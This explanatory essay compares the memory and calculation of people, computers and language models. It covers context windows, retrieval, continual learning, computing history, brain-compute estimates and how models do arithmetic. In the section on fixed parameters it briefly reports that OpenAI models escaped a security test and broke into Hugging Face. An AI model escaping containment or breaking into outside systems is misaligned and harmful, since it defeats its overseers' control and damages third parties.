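Models retain some passages word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The models had not memorised all of their training data, and how much of a book they had memorised varied with both the book and the model. But the researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy of a Harry Potter book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly verbatim parts of books from four commercial models.

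A large language model has plenty of room to store whole books. A novel takes up about half a megabyte as plain text, while 70 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each can hold about 31 gigabytes. Hardly anyone can recite a novel, so models are ahead of people in exact recall. But a model can recite only the texts it happened to memorize in training, most likely those that appeared many times in the data.

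### The context window

Information enters the context window as text, including the user's messages, any documents the user supplies and whatever the model has written so far. The parameters do not change, and the text stays in the window exactly as it came in.

Most models use a mechanism called attention to find things in the window. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process the latest token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The more closely a token's key matches, the more its value counts in the average. This is recall by content, without an address, as in a Hopfield network. Because the weights must add up to one, retrieval may fail when thousands of loosely matching tokens together outweigh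 the one that matters.

By late 2026, context windows of about a million tokens were standard among the leading developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. According to AI Toolbox, a software site, Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a million-token window for those two models, and the later Claude Fable 5 also has one.

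#### Human memory tests

Several researchers have treated the window as a model's working memory and given models tests designed for people. In the digit-span test, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it. People manage about seven digits on average, or five if they must say them backwards. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model it tested could repeat lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, but most managed only 11 to 20 digits backwards. The models still did much better than people, but reversing the list shortened their span by more than half, compared with about 30% for people.

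Another common test, the n-back task, presents a series of items and asks whether each one matches the item *n* places earlier. An early experiment with GPT-3.5, a model behind the first version of ChatGPT, estimated its working memory at about three items, similar to a person's. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models made the errors expected from someone counting back the wrong number of places. They may have misunderstood the instructions rather than forgotten the items, which makes the earlier estimate unreliable.

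*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more basic objection, which also applies to digit span. People have to hold the items in mind because the experimenter takes them away, whereas the model can look back at them in its context window. A fairer test would use information that never appears in the text, such as a number the model has picked but not written down. The paper's title refers to the models' failure to keep such hidden information. A model that writes out its reasoning could note the number there, but it would then be looking back at text again. The million-token window is therefore closer to a text that a person can reread than to the handful of chunks a person can keep in mind.

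#### Accuracy as the text grows

A long context window is useful only if the model can find the right information in it. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. The overall score fell by an average of 24.3% when it covered texts of up to a million tokens instead of stopping at 128,000. Part of that drop came from models whose windows were too short, because the test cut the middle out of any text that did not fit. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while one version of the Chinese model GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%.

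The losses also depended on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 remained excellent at learning a new task from examples in the text, but its score for finding particular items fell from 88 to 47. Huang and colleagues measured the finding score with an "eight-needle" test, in which the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight very similar requests hidden in a long conversation.

Newer models have almost closed that gap. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on an eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have solved a long-standing problem.

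Scores fall further when a model must combine many passages rather than find one. The GraphWalks test fills the window with a list of connections between points. In one version, the model has to name the points that lead directly to a given point, and in another it has to follow the connections outward for several steps. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports Anthropic's June 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5. The model scored 97.5 out of 100 on the first version with a million tokens. On the second, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) similarly found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 often did well on the basic tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder.

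Some models have trouble with much shorter texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, along with Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. All three lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window, and did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. People who memorise a list also tend to forget the middle, although probably for different reasons.

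Longer texts can also lead models to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents in their context windows. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. Many models also became more likely to describe people or things that the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such answers rose from 3% to 12%. The models had the correct text in their context windows throughout, so storing it exactly did not ensure that they recalled it accurately.

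### Outside stores

A language model can use anything a computer can store, if software brings it into the context window. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages whose lists are nearest, and pastes them into the window. Many systems also let the model write its own search queries, for the web or for a folder of files, and search again if the results are poor.

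Outside stores can hold as much as any disk and can cover events too recent for the training data, which ends on 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. They also make up for much of what the parameters lack. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, is meant to test recall from parameters alone. It warns against letting models use tools, because scores then become nearly perfect. However, these questions are about the easiest case for a search, because their answers are short and checkable.

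A search can fail because nobody saved the fact, because the question and the passage use different words, or because an outdated passage matches better than the current one. When it succeeds, the model still has to read the passage in its context window, where it has the same difficulties as with any long text.

Stores can also hold a record of the system's own work. A long programming job may fill the window several times. Until recently the usual remedy was compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. It introduced an experimental alternative with GPT-6 Astra for Codex, its programming tool. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search the earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. This preserves the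 full record, but the model has to recognise that it needs a detail before it can search for it.

### Why the parameters stay fixed

A language model's parameters do not change in ordinary use. The University of Sydney article illustrates this with the OpenAI models that escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model was the same after the break-in as before and "learned nothing from what it did". The article gives this as a reason to deny that a singularity has begun.

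The chief technical obstacle to continuous learning is catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on something new can badly damage what it learned before, because the same parameters serve many purposes. Training a model on legal contracts might make it worse at chemistry, whereas saving a file to a drive doesn't change the other files. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which further rounds of training reduced models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The damage grew with model size between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In other experiments, training on a series of new tasks also weakened models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions.

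Developers also have practical reasons to keep a model's parameters fixed after release. One set of parameters usually serves many users, so a falsehood learned from one user could reach all the others. A model that changed every day would also no longer be the one the developer tested before release.

Researchers have several partial remedies for forgetting:

- Replay mixes some of the old training data with the new.
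- Regularisation penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks.
- Isolation gives each task its own part of the network, or adds new parts.
- On-policy training has the model learn from answers that it produced itself, which tends to move the parameters less far from where they were.

Some of these methods work well under controlled conditions. With a small amount of replay and a suitable schedule for the size of the updates, models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters absorbed large new collections of text while losing almost no performance on the old text. Part of the forgetting may also be superficial. Hou and colleagues describe one group's finding that the network sometimes still held the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the task, and that this loss could be reversed.

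These methods are mostly used in planned rounds of training. A more radical approach, test-time training, updates parameters or other internal state while the model is working, but such updates count as lasting learning only if the system keeps them for later tasks. By August 2026, Hou and colleagues saw much of the field's effort moving outside the parameters, to memories that persist between sessions, libraries of reusable procedures that a system writes for itself, and working rules that it revises after mistakes. Such a system does improve with experience, somewhat as a person with amnesia might by keeping a very good notebook, but it has to find and read the right page each time.

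### People, computers and language models compared

The table uses Landauer's estimate for people and 3.6 bits per parameter for a model with a trillion parameters, because these estimates relate most clearly to recall.

| | People | Ordinary computers | Language-model systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | about 125 megabytes, with a few chunks in mind at once | a terabyte on one cheap drive | about 450 gigabytes in parameters; some 750,000 words in the window; outside stores of any size |
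| Exactness | mostly gist; false memories can feel certain | exact, and read failures normally produce an error | parameters keep mostly gist and a few texts verbatim; the window and outside stores keep exact text, which the model may still misreport |
| Updating from experience | continuous, without a separate training phase | immediate for records, but a saved file teaches the computer no skill | parameters change only with more training; notes can change at once |
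| Relevance of recall | a fragment or a chance reminder can bring back the rest | depends on an address, an index or a search program | matches by meaning, less reliably in long texts and when many passages matter |

The best language models can produce a far broader range of facts than one unaided person. Probably no one could answer 79% of obscure questions in law, medicine, software and philosophy from memory. Step 1 of the argument is therefore true of these models if "memory" means the number of facts a system can produce on request. A specialist may still remember more about a narrow subject, particularly one that few people have written about.

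If "memory" means exact storage, a language-model system surpasses people mainly because it has an ordinary computer attached. The model's parameters alone would be a poor way to store records. The model adds the ability to find a record from a vague description, much as people do.

People are still most clearly ahead of language models in learning from experience. Someone who spends a year on a project learns which colleague to ask, which shortcuts failed and what the client dislikes, and can remember most of this without looking it up. A language model with good notes can recover many of the same facts, but its parameters won't change over the year unless its developer trains it again.

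## How fast people and computers calculate

Until the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person who did sums for a living. Astronomers, insurers and armies gave the largest jobs to teams. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had a few mathematicians choose the formulas for a new set of tables. A second group broke the formulas into steps, and several dozen clerks carried out the steps, which were all additions and subtractions. The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in New York in 1938, employed several hundred people in much the same way. A team could do far more sums than one person, but each member could still work only as fast as a person with a pencil or a desk calculator.

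### The 1940s, when machines pulled ahead

Desk calculators, which still needed a clerk to press the keys, helped less than one might expect. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reproduces a test that the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published in 1909. A clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. The company was selling the machine, so the true gain was probably no more than sixfold.

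As late as 1946, a person with an abacus could beat a person with an electric calculator. On 12 November that year, the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator at Japan's postal ministry, and Private Thomas Wood, whom the army had picked as its best calculator operator in Japan. According to Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*, Matsuzaki added fifty numbers of three to six digits in about 75 seconds, while Wood took two minutes. Matsuzaki also won at subtraction, division and a mixed set of problems, and Wood won only at multiplication.

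The contest was closer than its score of four to one. Matsuzaki finished the mixed set only five seconds ahead, and Nordhaus treats multiplication and division as a draw. In the last round of multiplication, Matsuzaki got three of five answers right and Wood got four. Wood probably lost at addition because he had to key in every number, which took longer than the adding.

ENIAC, a much faster electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, had its public demonstration in February 1946, nine months before the contest. The army had funded it to calculate the paths of artillery shells. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours for one path, and ENIAC needed about 30 seconds. It could do 5,000 additions a second. Nordhaus estimates that a person takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers on paper, so ENIAC could add as fast as 35,000 people, many more than any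 team of human computers ever had.

Even the best mental calculators are far slower than the early computer ENIAC, which could multiply more than 350 pairs of ten-digit numbers every second. In 1980 Shakuntala Devi, an Indian performer, multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds at Imperial College London, and Guinness accepted the record. Steven Smith, who wrote a history of mental calculators, found the time unbelievable because it was so far ahead of any earlier one, though later records make it somewhat easier to believe. In February 2025 Guinness credited Aaryan Shukla, a 14-year-old from India, with multiplying ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35 seconds. By the school method, each of his pairs takes 64 single-digit multiplications, so he did the equivalent of about four a second. Devi's pair takes 169, so she did the equivalent of about six a second.

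### Nordhaus's common scale

Nordhaus put 253 devices, from the abacus to the computers of 2006, on one scale. A person calculating by hand counts as 1, which roughly means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80 seconds. For the oldest devices, he used the time they took to add. For later ones, he used formulas that also allow for memory and the length of the numbers, then counts of instructions per second, and finally how fast a machine ran a standard set of programs. He linked these measures by comparing machines that had scores on more than one of them.

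Errors could accumulate over such a long chain of measures, so Nordhaus tested it. A colleague had a Dell personal computer do a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. One of the formulas converted these timings into a computing power 470 billion times that of a person, close to the chained scale's figure of 410 billion.

On additions alone, the Dell was about 22 billion times as fast as a person working on paper. Much of the remaining difference on the scale comes from the credit its formula gives for memory and longer numbers. Since 22 billion was more than three times the world's population at the time, one desktop computer could add faster than everyone alive working together on paper.

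The table gives Nordhaus's median for each period. A person calculating by hand would take a million seconds, or 278 hours, to do a million units.

| Period | Computing power (person by hand = 1) | Cost of a million units, in 2006 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 3 cents |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.005 cents |
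| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 14 billionths of a cent |

On the best machines of 2006, calculating cost even less, about one seven-trillionth of what it cost by hand. Wages rose over the same period, so relative to hourly wages the cost fell by a factor ten times as large. The economy grew far more slowly than the cost fell.

Nearly all the improvement came after the Second World War. Until then, computing became cheaper by only a few percent a year, about as fast as the rest of the economy improved. Nordhaus found that 1944 fitted best as the year the trend changed, though the years around it fitted almost as well. From 1945 onwards, the average improvement was 45% a year.

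Nordhaus also estimated how much machine calculation the United States had for each hour that people worked. In 1900 it was about a thousandth of what one person could do by hand in an hour. By 1946 ENIAC could calculate faster than any individual, and around 1950 American machines together matched what the whole workforce could have done by hand. By 2005 the machines supplied about a trillion times as much calculation as the workforce could have done by hand.

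### One second of the fastest machine

TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of simultaneous equations. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the leader in November 2026 was LineShine, in Shenzhen, with 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second. That is about 80% of the theoretical maximum that TOP500 (2026) gives for it. Owners choose whether to enter, so faster machines may exist outside the list. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new entries to AI data centres taking up new hardware.

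A person with a pencil who takes seven seconds per addition does between eight and nine sums a minute. Matsuzaki did about 40 a minute on the abacus, and LineShine does about 1.3 × 10^20. The person with the pencil would need 490 billion years, about 35 times the age of the universe, to do what LineShine does in one second. If the world's roughly eight billion people shared that work and never stopped, they would need about 60 years.

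The machine's sums involve numbers of about 16 digits instead of five, so in that respect this comparison understates its advantage. But the comparison also overstates that advantage, because the TOP500 test suits supercomputers unusually well. A second test, called HPCG, requires the computer to fetch numbers from memory much more often, as many scientific programs do. LineShine came first on that test too, but with only 22 petaflops, or 1% of its TOP500 score. At that speed, everyone in the world would need about seven months to do what it does in one second.

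Supercomputers have kept getting faster since Nordhaus wrote, though at a slower rate. The fastest in November 2006 ran at 280,600 billion operations per second. LineShine is about 7,800 times as fast, a gain of 57% a year over two decades, compared with 87% a year between 1993 and 2006.

### How much computing a brain does

People also calculate, in a sense, without doing arithmetic. When someone catches a ball, their brain uses changing patterns of light to predict where the ball will be, then directs dozens of muscles. If that counts as calculation, a person who can't multiply 317 by 913 might still be doing a huge amount of it.

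Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarises his attempt to estimate the computing power needed to match the human brain, made for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many floating-point operations per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. He did not try to count such operations in the brain because nerve cells do not perform them. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only an old steel bridge to study. The builder can work out a number of bricks that would be enough, but not the smallest number that would do, and it has little meaning to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

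Carlsmith relies most on a count of the signals between nerve cells:

1. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. Each nerve cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving cell takes about one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the simple models leave something out.
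4. Multiplying these figures gives between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second.

Carlsmith thinks the same range probably covers learning too, and that slower processes, such as chemicals spreading between cells, add little. Both are guesses, because the science is unsettled. If every nerve cell needed as much computation as one very detailed model of a single cell uses, the total for the brain would rise to about 10^21.

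Another method starts with a part of the nervous system whose work a computer can imitate, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of about 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large, depending on whether one compares weight, number of cells, energy use or something else, which gives an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and movement, when it also does other things, such as adjusting to the light and anticipating motion. Neural networks that imitate the retina's output more fully need 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, which raises the estimate for the brain to between 10^16 and 10^20.

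Carlsmith also scaled up from image recognition. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10^9 operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, which would take the network 10^10 operations per second. Carlsmith multiplied this by 100 because people recognise things better, then assumed that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the whole brain, but he calls his inputs "very made-up".

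Physics offers something like an upper limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Thomas Landauer who measured memory) showed that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that much power could do about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations per second. This would be a strict limit only if the brain had to erase bits as computers do, and in theory a system can compute while erasing very few. Even so, most of the experts who gave Carlsmith an opinion thought that matching the brain would take far fewer operations per second.

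The last method compares how much information moves within brains and supercomputers. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate a range of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, which Carlsmith did not check.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. LineShine is about 2,000 times faster than the lower figure and 450 times slower than the higher one. It is also more than 20 times faster than the highest estimate from counting signals. The fastest machines have therefore probably passed the brain in this sense too, though the evidence is not conclusive.

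### Ten bits per second

The brain looks very slow when measured by what people do. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), the source of the lifetime limit on memory discussed earlier, surveys human performance. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is random letters, which carry more information each.

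Finger speed does not seem to set the limit. In blindfold contests, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate about 7 bits per second for Tetris, 10 for a professional player of the video game StarCraft, and up to 50 for recognising objects at a glance.

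Matsuzaki added his fifty numbers in 75 seconds. If they averaged four and a half digits, they contained about 750 bits, so he processed 10 bits per second. Shukla has added fifty five-digit numbers in under 19 seconds, or about 44 bits per second, which is roughly the rate at which people read.

The six million colour-sensing cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. People therefore act on about one bit for every hundred million that their senses collect. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which processes sensory information in parallel, from an "inner brain", which makes decisions one at a time. They cannot explain why the inner brain is so slow when a single nerve cell can transmit about 10 bits per second. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems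 to have a built-in speed limit and that nobody really knows why.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of ten bits per second counts only the differences in behaviour that change the outcome of a task, so it does not measure how much the brain computes. In typing, for example, pressing the right key harder adds nothing because the text comes out the same. Producing a small output can also take a lot of computation. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, used 650,000 artificial nerve cells to reduce a picture of 1.2 million bits to a choice among 1,000 categories, which is 10 bits. A brain could likewise need Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second to produce Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second of behaviour, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

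The survey may also leave out a lot of unconscious behaviour. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at the university, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but added that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Someone walking over rough ground constantly corrects their balance without noticing, and no one has a good count of how many of those corrections matter.

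Speed gives computers an advantage in some contests, but it is not enough for every task. When programs play StarCraft against people, the organisers limit how many actions per second the program may take. But ENIAC, which was already thousands of times faster than a person at arithmetic, could not have recognised a face at any speed, because nobody knew how to program it to do so. Zheng and Meister are therefore too quick to conclude that machines will excel at every task people now do simply because computing power doubles every two years.

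### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers had fairly easily reached adult level on intelligence tests and at checkers, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. People tend to expect the opposite, because algebra feels hard and seeing feels effortless. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, like Goldfeder and colleagues' explanation for people's weakness at chess. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, but little time to improve abstract reasoning, which is very recent.

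The figures above help explain the paradox. The VAX-11/780, a popular computer of the late 1970s, carried out about a million instructions per second. Nordhaus rates it at 150 million times the power of a person calculating by hand. Yet Moravec estimates that one retina does the equivalent of about a billion calculations per second, a thousand times as much as that computer could do. In Zheng and Meister's terms, arithmetic relies on the slow inner brain, so computers easily beat people at it, while seeing and walking rely on the outer brain.

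The paradox described the machines of its day, and faster hardware has weakened it. Carlsmith reports that by 2020 neural networks could sort photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, though they were still easier to fool than people.

### Forecasts of when hardware would match the brain

If hardware was the main thing machines lacked, predicting when it would catch up with the brain seemed worthwhile. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both did so by choosing a figure for the brain's speed and extending the trend in computer speeds until it reached that figure.

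| Forecast | Figure for the brain, in operations per second | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | supercomputers before 2010, $1,000 computers by 2030 | a supercomputer passed it in 2002 and a $700 graphics card in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | cheap machines in the 2020s | a $2,000 graphics card reached it in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | supercomputers about 2010, $1,000 computers about 2020 | a supercomputer passed it in 2013; $1,000 machines fell far short |

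Moravec's forecasts have held up well, if a graphics card counts without the rest of the computer. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the 1998 figure, which was also scaled up from edge detection. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was off by only about three years, but his forecast for prices was far too optimistic. By Carlsmith's figures, $1,000 bought roughly 10^13 operations per second in 2020, 2,000 times fewer than Kurzweil forecast. Gaming graphics cards gave better value but still fell short by a factor of at least a hundred.

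Correctly predicting when hardware would reach a given speed does not establish when computers would match human abilities. A fast enough computer still needs software, and both forecasters knew this and gave separate arguments that software would follow. Developers must also train neural networks, which means running them an enormous number of times. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned from about five million games. The machine that passed Moravec's first figure in 2002 simulated the Earth's climate, and it was no closer to human abilities than its slower predecessors.

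The forecasts also depend on the figure chosen for the brain. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002, 10^15 in 2008 and 10^17 in 2018, so even within Carlsmith's preferred range, the date when computers matched the brain varies by 16 years. If matching the brain takes 10^21 operations per second, no machine on the TOP500 list is fast enough yet.

The comparison for arithmetic is much less uncertain. Nordhaus warns that estimates for machines built before 1945 differ by as much as a factor of three, but an error of that size would move the date when machines overtook people by only two or three years. Step 2 of the argument, that machines surpass people in calculation, is therefore certain if "calculation" means arithmetic, and has been true since about 1945. If it means everything a brain does to see, move and think, the largest machines are probably faster,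 but this conclusion rests on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

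## How language models do arithmetic

The processors that run a language model almost never make an arithmetic mistake, yet the model can still get 317 × 913 wrong. This is because the processors use the model's parameters to calculate a probability for each possible next token, rather than multiplying the two numbers directly. If training left the parameters slightly off, the processors will correctly calculate a high probability for the wrong digits. A weather forecast can likewise be wrong even though the computer did all its calculations correctly.

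Every processor also contains an adder, a circuit that adds two numbers in one operation. A language model uses it billions of times for each token, but only on the model's internal values, not on the user's numbers.

### Cutting numbers into tokens

Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It also reports strong evidence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 does much the same and that Google's Gemini 2.5 gives every digit its own token.

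Grouping digits into tokens shortens the text but hides the individual digits. The network receives 347 as one token from a long list, so it has to learn in training that this token ends in 7. A token's value also depends on how many digits follow it. At the start of 123456, the token 123 stands for 123,000, but at the start of 1234567 it stands for 1,230,000.

Bie and colleagues asked several models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Many of its wrong answers were consistent with shifting one number sideways, as if it had added 5,555,550 instead of 555,555 to 123,456. But models that give each digit its own token made more of these shifting errors overall.

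### How one model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers studied the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for internal components that become active for recognisable reasons, then traced which ones led to the answer.

Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. It contained a component that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, which made answers ending in 5 more likely. Together the two paths gave 95.

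When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums without them. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of how it calculates.

The component for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also works outside written sums. It became active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded around 1960. The correct year was 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had evidently learned a reusable piece of addition rather than a list of answers, though Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of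 what the model computes.

### Addition by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models store numbers in a form that could supply both the size and the last digit. They tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

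Each model represents a number as a long list of values. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a simple formula reproduces much of the pattern in these lists. For a number *a*, the formula combines *a* itself with its position on four dials, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. The coordinates on a dial with *T* steps are cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). As *a* increases, its position on a single dial, plotted together with *a* itself, traces a helix.

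The model adds numbers by rotating around dials. On the dial with 10 steps, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving 6 steps and then 9 more makes one full turn plus 5 steps, so the sum of 36 and 59 ends in 5. On the dial with 100 steps, the same addition gives 95.

The large dial has a separate position for every sum below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small disturbance could turn 95 into 94. On the dial with two steps, 94 and 95 are on opposite sides. The small dials can therefore determine the exact digit once the large one has given the approximate size.

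To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in a sum and overwrote the model's internal state for that number with the helix of the original number. This pushed the model back towards the original answer almost as strongly as restoring the whole original state did. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the state entirely.

The formula worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably store numbers in additional ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival account, in which models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb held in individual neurons. Anthropic's component for 6 and 9 looks more like such a rule than a dial. The two groups studied different models with different methods, so both could be right.

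### What a long multiplication has to keep track of

Multiplication takes more work than addition, because every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. For 317 × 913 this makes nine small products. Each belongs in a column, and the work goes from right to left:

| Column | Products | Running sum, with the carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×3 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Tens | 7×1, 1×3 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 | 1 |
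| Hundreds | 7×9, 1×1, 3×3 | 73 + 1 = 74 | 4 | 7 |
| Thousands | 1×9, 3×1 | 12 + 7 = 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 3×9 | 27 + 1 = 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 2 | 2 | none |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 289,421. A person writes the carries on paper, but a model that answers at once has to work everything out internally. It also writes the answer from left to right, so it must produce the leading 2 first, although the school method reaches that digit last. The first digit of an answer can depend on the last digit of a number being multiplied. For example, 333 × 3 is 999, while 334 × 3 is 1,002.

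### Why models found multiplication hard to learn

In 2023, language models were poor at arithmetic. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step.

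Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of a problem to parts they had seen in training, without learning the general method. Wrong answers often had the correct first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can get both right without carrying out the full multiplication.

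Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated the middle digits of products in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* Most language models are transformers, a kind of network built around attention. The researchers trained a very small two-layer transformer on 80,800 examples, mostly products of two four-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. It got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer version did no better. Both models learned the digits at the ends but never the four in the middle.

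A second small network with the same two-layer design reached 100%. Its training examples at first included the written steps, but the researchers removed more of the steps in each round until only the questions and answers remained. The network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions in the text. The second layer then collected the results needed to compute each digit of the answer.

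Bai and colleagues argue that ordinary training gets stuck. Its small changes are enough for the network to learn the digits at either end of the answer. But a middle digit depends on many products at once, and the network settles into a state from which no small change lets it combine them all.

Their remedy was to train the network to also predict the running sum at each digit, which in the example above is 21, then 12, then 74 and so on. The small network then reached 99% without practising on written steps. The remedy is specific to multiplication, since the trainer has to know the method to supply the running sums. Bai and colleagues also mention a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after ordinary training on multiplication, so the failure isn't universal.

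*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication itself requires connections between distant digits, and attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single line. If the small products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters can do the whole multiplication. That may well be true, but language models read and write in a single line, so they still face the difficulty.

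### Accuracy in 2026

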